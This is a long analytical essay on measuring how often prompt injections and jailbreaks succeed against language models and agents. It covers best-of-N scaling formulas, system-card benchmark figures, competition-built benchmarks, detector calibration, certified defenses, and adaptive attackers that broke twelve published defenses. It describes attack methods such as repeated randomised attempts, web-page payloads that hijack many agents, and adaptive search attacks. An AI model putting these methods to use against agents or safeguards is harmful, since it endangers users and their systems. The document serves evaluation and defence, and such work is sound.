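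1 − C(n − *c*, k) ÷ C(n, k).

With three successes in 200 attempts, the formula gives a 14% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. It is valid only if the order of the attempts doesn't matter, so it doesn't suit an attacker who learns from earlier failures. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, note that it also can't estimate the risk for more attempts than the tester made (k > n). For those larger budgets, the tester needs a model of how the risk grows with the number of attempts.

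### Independent attempts at a constant rate

In the simplest model, every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, ASR at k is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100, and 99.3% for 500. At first the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, and then it levels off near 100%.

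The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 provides data for testing this formula. Anthropic reports results on a 28-scenario benchmark of 1,130 prompt injections from a public competition.

| Model | ASR at 1, reported | ASR at 15, predicted | ASR at 15, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

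The formula predicts too much risk for all three models. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even if the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 were as low as 0.15%, the formula would still predict 2.2%.

### Targets that differ in difficulty

The formula fails because the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard targets. An extreme case is the same card's test of computer-use agents, where 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards. If every attempt had a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios within 200 attempts at each. Instead, all 15 successes came from one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

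Attackers break the easy targets early, and breaking them again doesn't raise ASR at k, so later increases must come from targets that attacks rarely or never break. If attempts on each target are independent, the constant-rate formula therefore gives an upper limit on ASR at k, and the true figure is lower whenever some targets are easier to break than others.

Feng and colleagues describe the differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α ÷ (α + β). Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives the share of targets that survive k attempts:

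1 − ASR at k = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k) ÷ [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)] ≈ C × k^(−α).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β). The approximation holds for large k. At a constant rate, each further attempt removes the same percentage of the surviving targets. Under the Beta model, each doubling of the total number of attempts removes the same percentage, which is about 10% if α is 0.15.

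A plot of ln(1 − ASR) against k shows which pattern a system follows. If every attempt has the same success rate p, the plot is a straight line with slope ln(1 − p). Under the Beta model, the plot is a curve that flattens as k grows, and it becomes a straight line with slope −α only if the horizontal axis is changed to ln k.

For example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates (ASR) of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The values of ln(1 − ASR) are −0.05, −0.41 and −0.99, which is a fall of 0.040 per attempt between 1 and 10 attempts but only 0.0065 between 10 and 100. If each attempt had a constant 4.7% chance of success, ASR would have been 99% at 100 attempts. The success rates themselves are doubtful, because Anthropic and Gray Swan later corrected grading problems in the benchmark.

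### Two published figures don't fix the curve

The constant-rate formula is wrong for Sol. Fitting a better model to Sol's two published rates doesn't give a reliable estimate of the risk at 1,000 attempts, because very different models fit both rates. In the table below, the Beta model has α = 0.146 and β = 4.56. In the last column, attacks work 13.8% of the time in 22.4% of scenarios and never work in the others.

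| Attempts | Constant rate | Beta model | Most scenarios unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 38% | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 43% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% | 22% |

An attacker would break half the scenarios after about 22 attempts with a constant success rate and after about 480 under the Beta model. If most scenarios are unbreakable, the attacker would never break half. The two models that fit nearly agree at ten attempts, where they give 16% and 17%, so another measurement at a small budget would hardly help distinguish them, and a longer test is needed.

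Feng and colleagues extend their model to allow for unbreakable targets. If attacks never succeed against a share π of targets, ASR at k levels off at 1 − π instead of 100%. A hard limit on what an agent can do might produce such targets. However, a target that has survived 200 attempts may not be unbreakable, because its attack success rate could be one in 10,000.

### Claude Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts

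In the graphical interface test of Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, Anthropic found that the attack success rate rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% at 200 without safeguards, and from 9.7% to 57.1% with them. If every attempt had independently succeeded at the first-attempt rate, both systems would almost certainly have failed in every scenario long before the 200th attempt.

The 200-attempt figures are all multiples of one fourteenth, which matches the 14 scenarios that Anthropic describes in later cards. The attacker therefore broke 11 scenarios without safeguards and eight with them. This attacker refined its attacks between attempts, so the risk could have grown even faster than it would at a constant success rate per attempt. The attacker still failed in three scenarios even without safeguards, which shows how much the scenarios differed.

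The safeguards reduced the attack success rate by 46% for a single attempt but by only 27% within 200 attempts. The 27% reduction is uncertain because it comes from a difference of three scenarios, for which McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of at least 0.25.

In the coding test, the attacker's success rate was 0% at one attempt and at 200, with or without safeguards. The 0% at 200 attempts is much stronger evidence than the 0% at one. Against the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, 0.3% of single attempts succeeded in the same test, but the attacker broke 10% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

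Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real deployments than in its computer-use test. The test uses an attacker optimized against Claude and simplified scenarios in which the agent can always find the injection.

### What a rounded 0.1% can hide

Anthropic's June 2026 card reports results on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which draws on attacks that experts developed against many models. When an attacker gets one attempt, three Claude models look the same.

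| Model | ASR at 1 | ASR at 100 | Lowest single-attempt rate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1% | 6.1% | 0.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.10% |

The last column solves the constant-rate formula for the single-attempt rate, which must be at least 1 − (1 − ASR at k)^(1/k) if attempts are independent. Rates from 0.05% to 0.15% all round to 0.1%, so Opus 4.8 could be twice as easy to attack as Mythos 5 even though the first column shows the same rate for both. All three rates could also be 0.10%, with the successes against Mythos 5 concentrated in fewer scenarios. A second decimal place would help distinguish these explanations.

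The twofold difference at 100 attempts is less certain than it looks, because the benchmark has only 19 scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, the averages of 4.8% and 9.6% are equivalent to 0.9 and 1.8 broken scenarios, so one vulnerable scenario could account for the whole difference.

Grading errors could also explain figures this small. If a grader mistakes one failed attempt in 2,000 for a success, the ASR at 100 would be 4.9% even if no attack ever worked.

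### Ratios and rankings change with k

On the competition benchmark, the attack success rate against Sol is about 15 times that against Opus 5 at one attempt and 10 times at 15 attempts. The ratio would shrink even if every scenario were equally difficult, because neither rate can exceed 100%. If each attempt had a constant 3.1% chance of success against Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5, the ratio would be 12.7 at 15 attempts, 5.3 at 100 and 1.2 at 1,000. An attacker making 1,000 attempts would very likely break either system, although Opus 5 would still take far more attempts on average.

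The first ratio is also imprecise, since rounding alone means it could be anywhere from about 12 to 21. Another weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had some.

An advantage at one attempt can disappear completely after many attempts. In the graphical interface test without safeguards, 28.0% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, compared with 17.8% against Opus 4.6. At 200 attempts, both models had an ASR of 78.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 41.8% with extended thinking and 19.0% without it at one attempt, but 92.9% in both cases at 200 attempts.

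The attack that works best on the first attempt may not work best after many, so a developer who tests only one attempt per request can prepare for the wrong attack. Feng and colleagues tested a trained model that writes strings to append to a request, and a simpler method that randomly alters letters and capitalization. On their fitted curves, the trained model succeeds against GPT-4.1-mini about 27% of the time at one attempt and the random method about 15%. The random method is ahead by the 15th attempt, and at 1,000 attempts it had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

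### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Testing 1,000 attempts per request is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result. Hughes and colleagues found an early regularity in 2024 with Best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many randomly altered versions of a request until one works. They observed that

−ln(ASR at N) ≈ *a* × N^(−*b*).

They estimated *a* and *b* from small budgets and extended the line to larger ones. The fit was empirical, and the slope varied between attacks, models and graders. Feng and colleagues showed that the Beta model gives almost the same formula when ASR is close to 100%, with *b* equal to α.

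Their own method first estimates α from the number of successes on each request. It then starts from the measured ASR at n and projects it to a larger budget N:

ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if ASR is 60% at 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted ASR at 1,000 attempts is 80%. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a larger α means faster growth, although they write the opposite in one passage.

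They tested the method on 159 forbidden requests, with three attacks, two models and two graders. To measure the true rates, they made 10,000 attempts per request in each of the 12 combinations. When they used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR at 1,000 attempts, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The usual approach, which applies the constant-rate formula to each request separately, was off by 12.04 points. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, it assigns that request a success rate of zero, and so predicts that further attempts will never succeed.

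The average error is small, but nine of the 12 predictions were too low, the worst by six points. A safety estimate should preferably overstate the risk. The Beta distribution fitted well in only nine combinations. More importantly, the attacks broke at least 72% of requests within 1,000 attempts in every combination. On a well-defended system, 100 attempts per request might yield few successes or none, which would make α very hard to estimate.

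Feng and colleagues advise spreading a fixed total number of attempts over many requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, they estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws* addresses when the risk should grow slowly and when quickly. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive the share of targets that survive k attempts as

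1 − ASR at k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

How quickly the number of surviving targets falls depends on the safest ones. If some targets are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the number falls polynomially, as in the Beta model. If even the safest target gives an unsafe reply 1% of the time, μ is about 0.01 and the number eventually falls exponentially. Another 500 attempts would then remove more than 99% of the surviving targets.

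In Halder and colleagues' experiments, plain requests to small open models followed the polynomial pattern. Adding an adversarial string to the requests could switch a small Llama model to exponential growth, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed polynomial under attack. A developer who extrapolates from weak attacks could therefore badly underestimate the risk from a strong one. Halder and colleagues don't report how accurately their formula predicts results at budgets beyond those they measured.

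In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead predict how likely the worst of many new queries is to produce a given harmful output. They estimate this probability for each query in a small test, even when it is tiny, and use the ten highest values to forecast the highest probability, p, in a much larger set. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which here implies that −ln p falls by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

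Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the harmful output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁶ probability. This tenfold step shrinks the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more such steps shrink it to about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the harmful output about 0.04% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of just the most dangerous ones.

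A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 0.04% could easily mean a true value of 0.4%. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, not of every answer that would help an attacker. The new queries came from the same source as the old ones, and the forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which their method doesn't account for.

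### What limits k in deployment

A test can allow 200 attempts per scenario because nobody interrupts the attacker. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model and points out that repeated attempts against a real system increase the chance of detection. Repeated attempts also take time and money.

A simple model shows how much detection can help. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the developer notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and bans the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is

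p ÷ (p + *d* − p*d*).

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 2% chance of being detected and leading to a ban, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned, and the account lasts about 46 attempts on average. Without detection, the attacker would eventually succeed. But a ban only helps if the attacker can't easily return. With ten accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to 62%. A developer that wants to use bans as evidence of safety therefore has to know what share of failed attempts it detects and how hard it is to open a new account.

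Per-account limits also do little against many attackers at once. Feng and colleagues distinguish repeated attempts on one target from attempts on random targets. When every attempt has a new random target, the differences in difficulty average out and the constant-rate formula applies again. On the competition benchmark, one attacker with 15 attempts at a single scenario has a 20% chance of success against Sol. If 15 attackers each make one attempt at a randomly chosen scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 38%.

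The same reasoning applies to Opus 5, whose ASR at 15 is only 2.0% for a single attacker. If 100 independent attackers each make 15 attempts on scenarios drawn at random, two of them will succeed on average, and the developer faces an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

With prompt injection, an attacker can make many attempts with one payload. Anthropic notes that a payload on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and the payload works 0.2% of the time, it will hijack about 20 of them. No user's account would show a suspicious series of failures, because each agent would encounter the attack only once.

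## What does a test on known attacks say about new ones?

A developer can test a defense only on attacks that already exist, but users will also face attacks that nobody has invented yet. How well a test predicts the success of new attacks depends on how much the test attacks differ from the ones the developer used to build the defense.

### Four ways to hold attacks back

Machine learning researchers usually build a system on one part of their data and test it on another. They can split attack data in four ways, which the table lists from least to most demanding.

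| What is new in the test | Example | Why the test can be easier than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A known jailbreak template with a new forbidden request | A filter can match the template's wording and ignore the request |
| The variant | The same template in another language | The people who built the defense often choose the variants |
| The attack family | Role-play attacks, for a filter built on coded requests | Families overlap, and attacks from one collection share quirks of format |
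| The date of invention | Attacks that people devise after the developer has frozen the defense | Inventors borrow from attacks that the developer already knew |

The Rapid Response study used new goals for its 240-fold figure and new variants for its 15-fold figure. It did not test an unfamiliar family of attacks, because the classifier had learned from an example of every strategy.

To test a defense on unfamiliar attack families, researchers can build it on all families but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each family. They can do the same with whole datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) cites work in which ordinary train-test splits overstated the accuracy of prompt injection detectors by several points compared with leaving out a dataset. Many of the detectors' features were shortcuts specific to one dataset. For example, if the attacks in a dataset are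 longer than its harmless texts, a detector can score well just by measuring length.

Even an attack family that the developer left out can influence the defense. The underlying language model's training data may include published attacks from that family. A developer who revises the defense after seeing the results on that family, then tests again, has also started to use the family to develop the defense.

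Live competitions come closest to testing new attacks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a one-week bug bounty run with Gray Swan. Experts attacked Claude Sonnet 5 and other models in 11 new scenarios without knowing which was which. The attack success rate was 0.19% against Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 14.29% against the weakest model. Each expert could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so the rate does not count repeated use of a working attack. The Claude models also ran without Anthropic's product safeguards, so the bounty did not test those defenses. Anthropic was still setting up a bounty for Opus 5 when it released that model in July.

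### What a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes how much a rate could vary if the tester drew more attacks from the same source. In the September 2026 coding test, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2.3% to 3.1%. The stronger attacker, which Anthropic says was trained for longer and on more diverse attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios.

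The arithmetic of the first interval was correct. Allowing for the shared scenarios would have widened it, but not to anywhere near 90%, because it concerned only the first attacker.

A simple calculation shows how much unfamiliar attacks can matter. Suppose a test establishes that known kinds of attack succeed at most 1% of the time, and that a share *w* of real attacks are of other kinds. Without any evidence about those, the upper limit on the overall success rate is

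(1 − *w*) × 1% + *w* × 100%.

If *w* is 10%, the limit is 10.9%. Millions more attempts with known attacks could lower it only to 10%. The share *w* can also change, because attackers whose usual methods fail will look for others.

### A benchmark built from competitions

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark grew out of public competitions in which many people search for new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first competition, which Anthropic proposed. The partners included the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. In total, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

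Of the competition's 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a user's task, and the participant controlled one thing the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. The participants' task was easier than a real attacker's because they could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action to cause.

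In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model checked the reply. The published success rates therefore leave out many hijackings that an attentive user could have noticed. The most robust models carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and only 24% to 46% of those harmful attempts also passed the check on the reply.

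Overall, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the tool-use scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues give a rate of 4.82% with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is this narrow because there were tens of thousands of attempts, but a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results. One person's template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. Against two of the models, successes became sharply more frequent at about the time participants found such templates, and an interval calculated the day before would not have predicted that increase.

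The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5 about 0% of the time. The difficulty of a benchmark built from past attacks depends heavily on which models those attacks first succeeded against.

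The version in Anthropic's system cards uses newer scenarios and keeps only attacks that transferred well between the models in the competition. These attacks reasonably approximate what an attacker would try first on an unfamiliar model. However, the selection excludes attacks that work on only one model, and those would be useful to someone targeting that model's users.

### From 2.0% to 4.8%

In July 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 on this benchmark. In September, the figure was 4.8%. Several things had changed between the two runs:

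- Gray Swan had added about 670 attacks, which brought the total from 1,130 to 1,804.
- The number of scenarios had risen from 28 to 37.
- Anthropic now left its blocking classifiers on, so Opus 4.8 answered some requests in place of Opus 5. In July, Opus 4.8 had scored 5.5%.
- Anthropic had stopped reporting results for models that had been targets in the competitions, which freed more attacks for use.

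Chance plays a part too, since the same attack can succeed on one try and fail on the next.

If every scenario counts equally, 2.0% of 28 scenarios is 0.6 broken scenarios, and 4.8% of 37 is 1.8. If the original 28 had not changed, the nine new scenarios would need an average success rate of about 13.5% to explain the whole rise, which one or two vulnerable scenarios could produce.

The results for Fable 5 give some indirect evidence. Mythos 5, the same underlying model, scored 2.6% in July without rerouting, and Fable 5 scored 6.5% in September with it. The score rose 2.5-fold, about as much as for Opus 5. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 1.13% of rerouted runs and 1.43% of the others, so Anthropic concludes that rerouting did no harm on this benchmark. But the two groups of runs differ in the type of task as well as in the model that answered, which weakens the comparison. Most rerouting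 happens in coding scenarios, and coding attacks rarely succeeded against Fable 5.1 anyway.

The new attacks and scenarios are probably the main cause, but Anthropic could check this by running Opus 5 on the original 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks with the classifiers on. If the result were still about 2.0%, rerouting would not be the cause. Reporting the nine new scenarios separately would show how much they contributed.

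### When the tested model was also a target

People in a competition tailor their attacks to the models they are attacking, so a benchmark made from those attacks is harder for those models than for others. For example, in the rerun of the 2,679 attacks, about 67 (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. The 2,679 included the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 in the competition, and at least half of those worked again. Without those 44, the success rate would have been about 1.7% or lower.

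Anthropic has become stricter about this bias. Its June and July cards included models that had been targets, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but marked their scores as not directly comparable. In September it began reporting only models that had not been targets. This makes the comparison fairer but drops some older models that readers might want to follow over time.

Some bias can remain. Models from one developer may share weaknesses, so attacks tailored to an older Claude model could work unusually well on a newer one. They could also work unusually poorly, because after the first competition Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models. If a developer trains its next model on those attacks, similar ones will be less new to that model.

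Automated attackers can cause the same problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes a test in which Gray Swan's attacker inserted injections into 85 recorded agent tasks. The report warns against relying on comparisons between models, since Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. A low success rate on another company's model could mean that the model is robust or that the attacker was trained against different models.

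### A test set that developers may have reused

In the browser test in Anthropic's June 2026 card, professional red-teamers got ten attempts in each of 129 environments. With the safeguards then in use, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 25 environments. Anthropic writes that it developed updated safeguards "in response". With these in place, no attack succeeded in any environment.

If the safeguards' developers had never seen these attacks, the result would give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar environments in which an attack succeeds. If they built the update from the 25 failures, the result shows only that they fixed problems they already knew about. Anthropic doesn't say which is true. It says the environments were "never seen during training", but that may refer only to training the model, not to developing the safeguards.

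Reusing test attacks can mislead even when nobody trains on them. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a safeguard, each of which would fail in 2% of environments. Each version has a 7% chance of a perfect score on 129 environments. If the versions fail independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score. The developer would then report zero failures for a safeguard that is no better than the other 19.

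The updated safeguards also improved the results for other models. For example, the number of environments with a successful attack on Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking fell from 60 to seven. Anthropic later reported scores of 0 out of 129 for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. None of these results shows how well the defenses would work against new attacks, because every model faced the same environments.

To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to state which attacks the developers had seen before they froze the update and how many versions they had tried on the 129 environments. Running the frozen version once on attacks the developers had never seen would be even better.

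The September card partly fills this gap with 110 environments. With the prompt injection probes and the action classifier both on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5. For a model with no failures, the upper bound is 2.7%. But Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the 110 environments come from the earlier 129. And the red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, which is older than the June safeguards, so the attacks may be older than the safeguards too.

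The September set is also a weaker test of the safeguards, because without them attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only 10 environments. Even if the safeguards prevented all 10, they could still miss up to 26% of such cases at 95% confidence. In June, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 environments without safeguards, and the same calculation gives 4%. The June result is therefore more precise, but only the September result could be evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

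### Detectors outside familiar territory

Biswas tested how well three published prompt injection detectors catch kinds of attack that differ from those used to set them up. Each detector gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be an attack. For each one, he set a threshold that would block 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset, and kept it fixed. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

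| Detector | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Scams or misinformation hidden in documents | Changes of task hidden in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 14% | 65% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 53% | 1% | 22% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 84% | 8% | 90% | 97% |

The detectors did much better on jailbreaks than on direct injections, even though the direct injections came from the same dataset as the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. Biswas suggests that jailbreaks are closer to the data the detectors were trained on. Whether an attack is in-distribution therefore depends on the training data as well as on the dataset used to choose the threshold.

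False alarm rates also changed, and ProtectAI-v2 blocked 40% of harmless documents at a threshold meant to block 1%. Many of the missed attacks worked. The two larger detectors missed 53% to 68% of the hidden injections that succeeded when Biswas ran them on two small open models.

A detector is calibrated if about 10% of the texts it scores at 0.1 are attacks, and likewise for other scores. Developers often check this with a single error figure for attacks and harmless texts combined. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on hidden scams and misinformation, this error was 0.06, but the attacks' scores were on average 0.91 below the correct value of 1.

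The 0.91 shows that the attacks scored alarmingly low, but it doesn't really measure calibration. Attacks made up about 7% of that test, so a useless detector that gave every text a score of 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated overall and have an error of 0.93 on attacks alone. Good overall calibration is therefore no evidence that a detector recognizes attacks.

Biswas also emphasizes that the detectors rated the attacks they missed as at least 99% likely to be harmless, on average. This follows largely from his thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack is one that scored below the threshold, so the detector must have rated it more than 97% likely to be harmless.

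A fourth detector shows most clearly how a threshold can stop fitting. Biswas asked a general-purpose language model whether each text contained an injection and used the probability of "yes" as the score. On hidden changes of task, a random attack scored higher than a random harmless document 91% of the time, yet the fixed threshold missed 80% of attacks. The threshold blocked only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a developer could lower it using harmless documents alone, without having seen the new attacks. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix ProtectAI-v2, which scored attacks of this kind above harmless documents only 42% of the time.

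### What a certificate guarantees

Some researchers try to replace tests on particular attacks with a certificate, a mathematical bound that holds under stated assumptions. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) derives one for SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks that add a string of characters to a request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. The added strings are usually fragile, so the changes tend to break them.

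The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters of its string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that this is too strict. On Llama 2, the success rate fell exponentially with the number of changed characters but leveled off at about 1.3%. They assume instead that such an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. Each copy then defeats the attack with probability

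α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least *k* of the changes fall in the added string),

and a majority vote over N copies works with probability

Σ C(N, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(N − *t*), summed from *t* = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, including 100 in the added string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of the 240. With *k* = 6 and ε = 5%, α is at least 93%. SmoothLLM with ten copies then stops the attack with a probability above 99.99%.

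This figure depends on the 5%, which comes from the average success rate of the attacks they measured. Suppose 5% of the strings still work after any changes and the rest always fail. The average is the same, but voting does nothing against the strings that still work, so the defense stops 95% of attacks instead of 99.99%. The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the altered copies, and it doesn't cover a jailbreak that uses persuasion in ordinary language unless someone measures how well that attack works despite typing errors. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted curves may not hold for other attacks or models.

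Another kind of certificate covers a specified distribution of prompts. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, which links related prompts in a graph and generates conversations by moving through it. The simplest version picks prompts at random, and the most advanced steers toward a harmful goal. A language model grades the responses, and the Clopper-Pearson method gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of a catastrophic response. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound exceeded 70% on cybercrime under one distribution.

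A high lower bound on the attack success rate is strong evidence of danger if the grader is right, because an attacker could generate conversations the same way and expect to succeed at least that often. Attackers don't pick their conversations at random, so a low upper bound is much weaker evidence of safety.

How far the guarantee extends to other attackers can be calculated. If an attacker uses every prompt at most B times as often as the certified distribution does, then

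attacker's success rate ≤ B × certified upper bound.

With a certified bound of 1% and B = 5, the attacker succeeds at most 5% of the time. But if the attacker always sends one prompt that the distribution produces once in a million draws, B is one million and the bound is useless. If the distribution never produces the prompt, no finite B exists.

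## What happens to reported rates when attackers adapt to the defense?

A static attack set can't show how often attacks succeed once attackers study a safeguard and look for what it misses. When researchers have had capable attackers do this, attack success rates that were near zero have often risen above 90%.

### Lessons from ciphers and image classifiers

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security specialists still assume that the attacker knows the design when they test a system, because a design is hard to keep secret and much harder to replace than a key.

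Machine learning researchers had to relearn the principle after they found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mistake one object for another. Attackers could find these changes with the gradient, which shows how much each pixel affects the output. Many defenses made the gradient uninformative but left the weakness in place. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defenses of this kind by working around the gradient. Developers then began to run their own adaptive tests, but in 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke more published defenses with attacks designed for each one. Some of those defenses had already passed an adaptive test that was too weak.

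*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers working on language models have forgotten this history. Most developers of defenses reuse a fixed collection of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack with little compute and without adapting it to the defense. Compute is part of the reason. Attacks on image classifiers are reliable and need little of it, whereas Greedy Coordinate Gradient sends a language model about 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimize a string of 20 tokens (words or word fragments).

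Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with attack success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The Nasr team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve defenses of four types.

| Type | Defenses | Idea |
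|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra text in the prompt shows the model what to trust, repeats the user's request or discourages harmful answers |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags attacks |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | A hidden check shows whether outside text has changed the model's behavior |

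The attackers all worked in a loop: propose an attack, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. They differed in who or what did the revising:

- A gradient method, used only against RPO, calculated which tokens to change.
- A reinforcement learning method trained a language model to attack. The model had five tries per session, saw the outcome of each, and updated its parameters across 32 sessions. It also received the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
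- A search method had one language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts while another scored them from 1 to 10. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

These methods need different levels of access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's parameters and gradients, those who can see its output probabilities, and those who see only the text it generates.

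Most of the twelve defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks exceeded 90% against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with a standard benchmark's static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The reinforcement learning attacker reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The team followed each defense's original test procedure where it could, so these figures can't be used to rank the defenses.

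The team ran both the static attack and the search method against seven of the defenses, using the same 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
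| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

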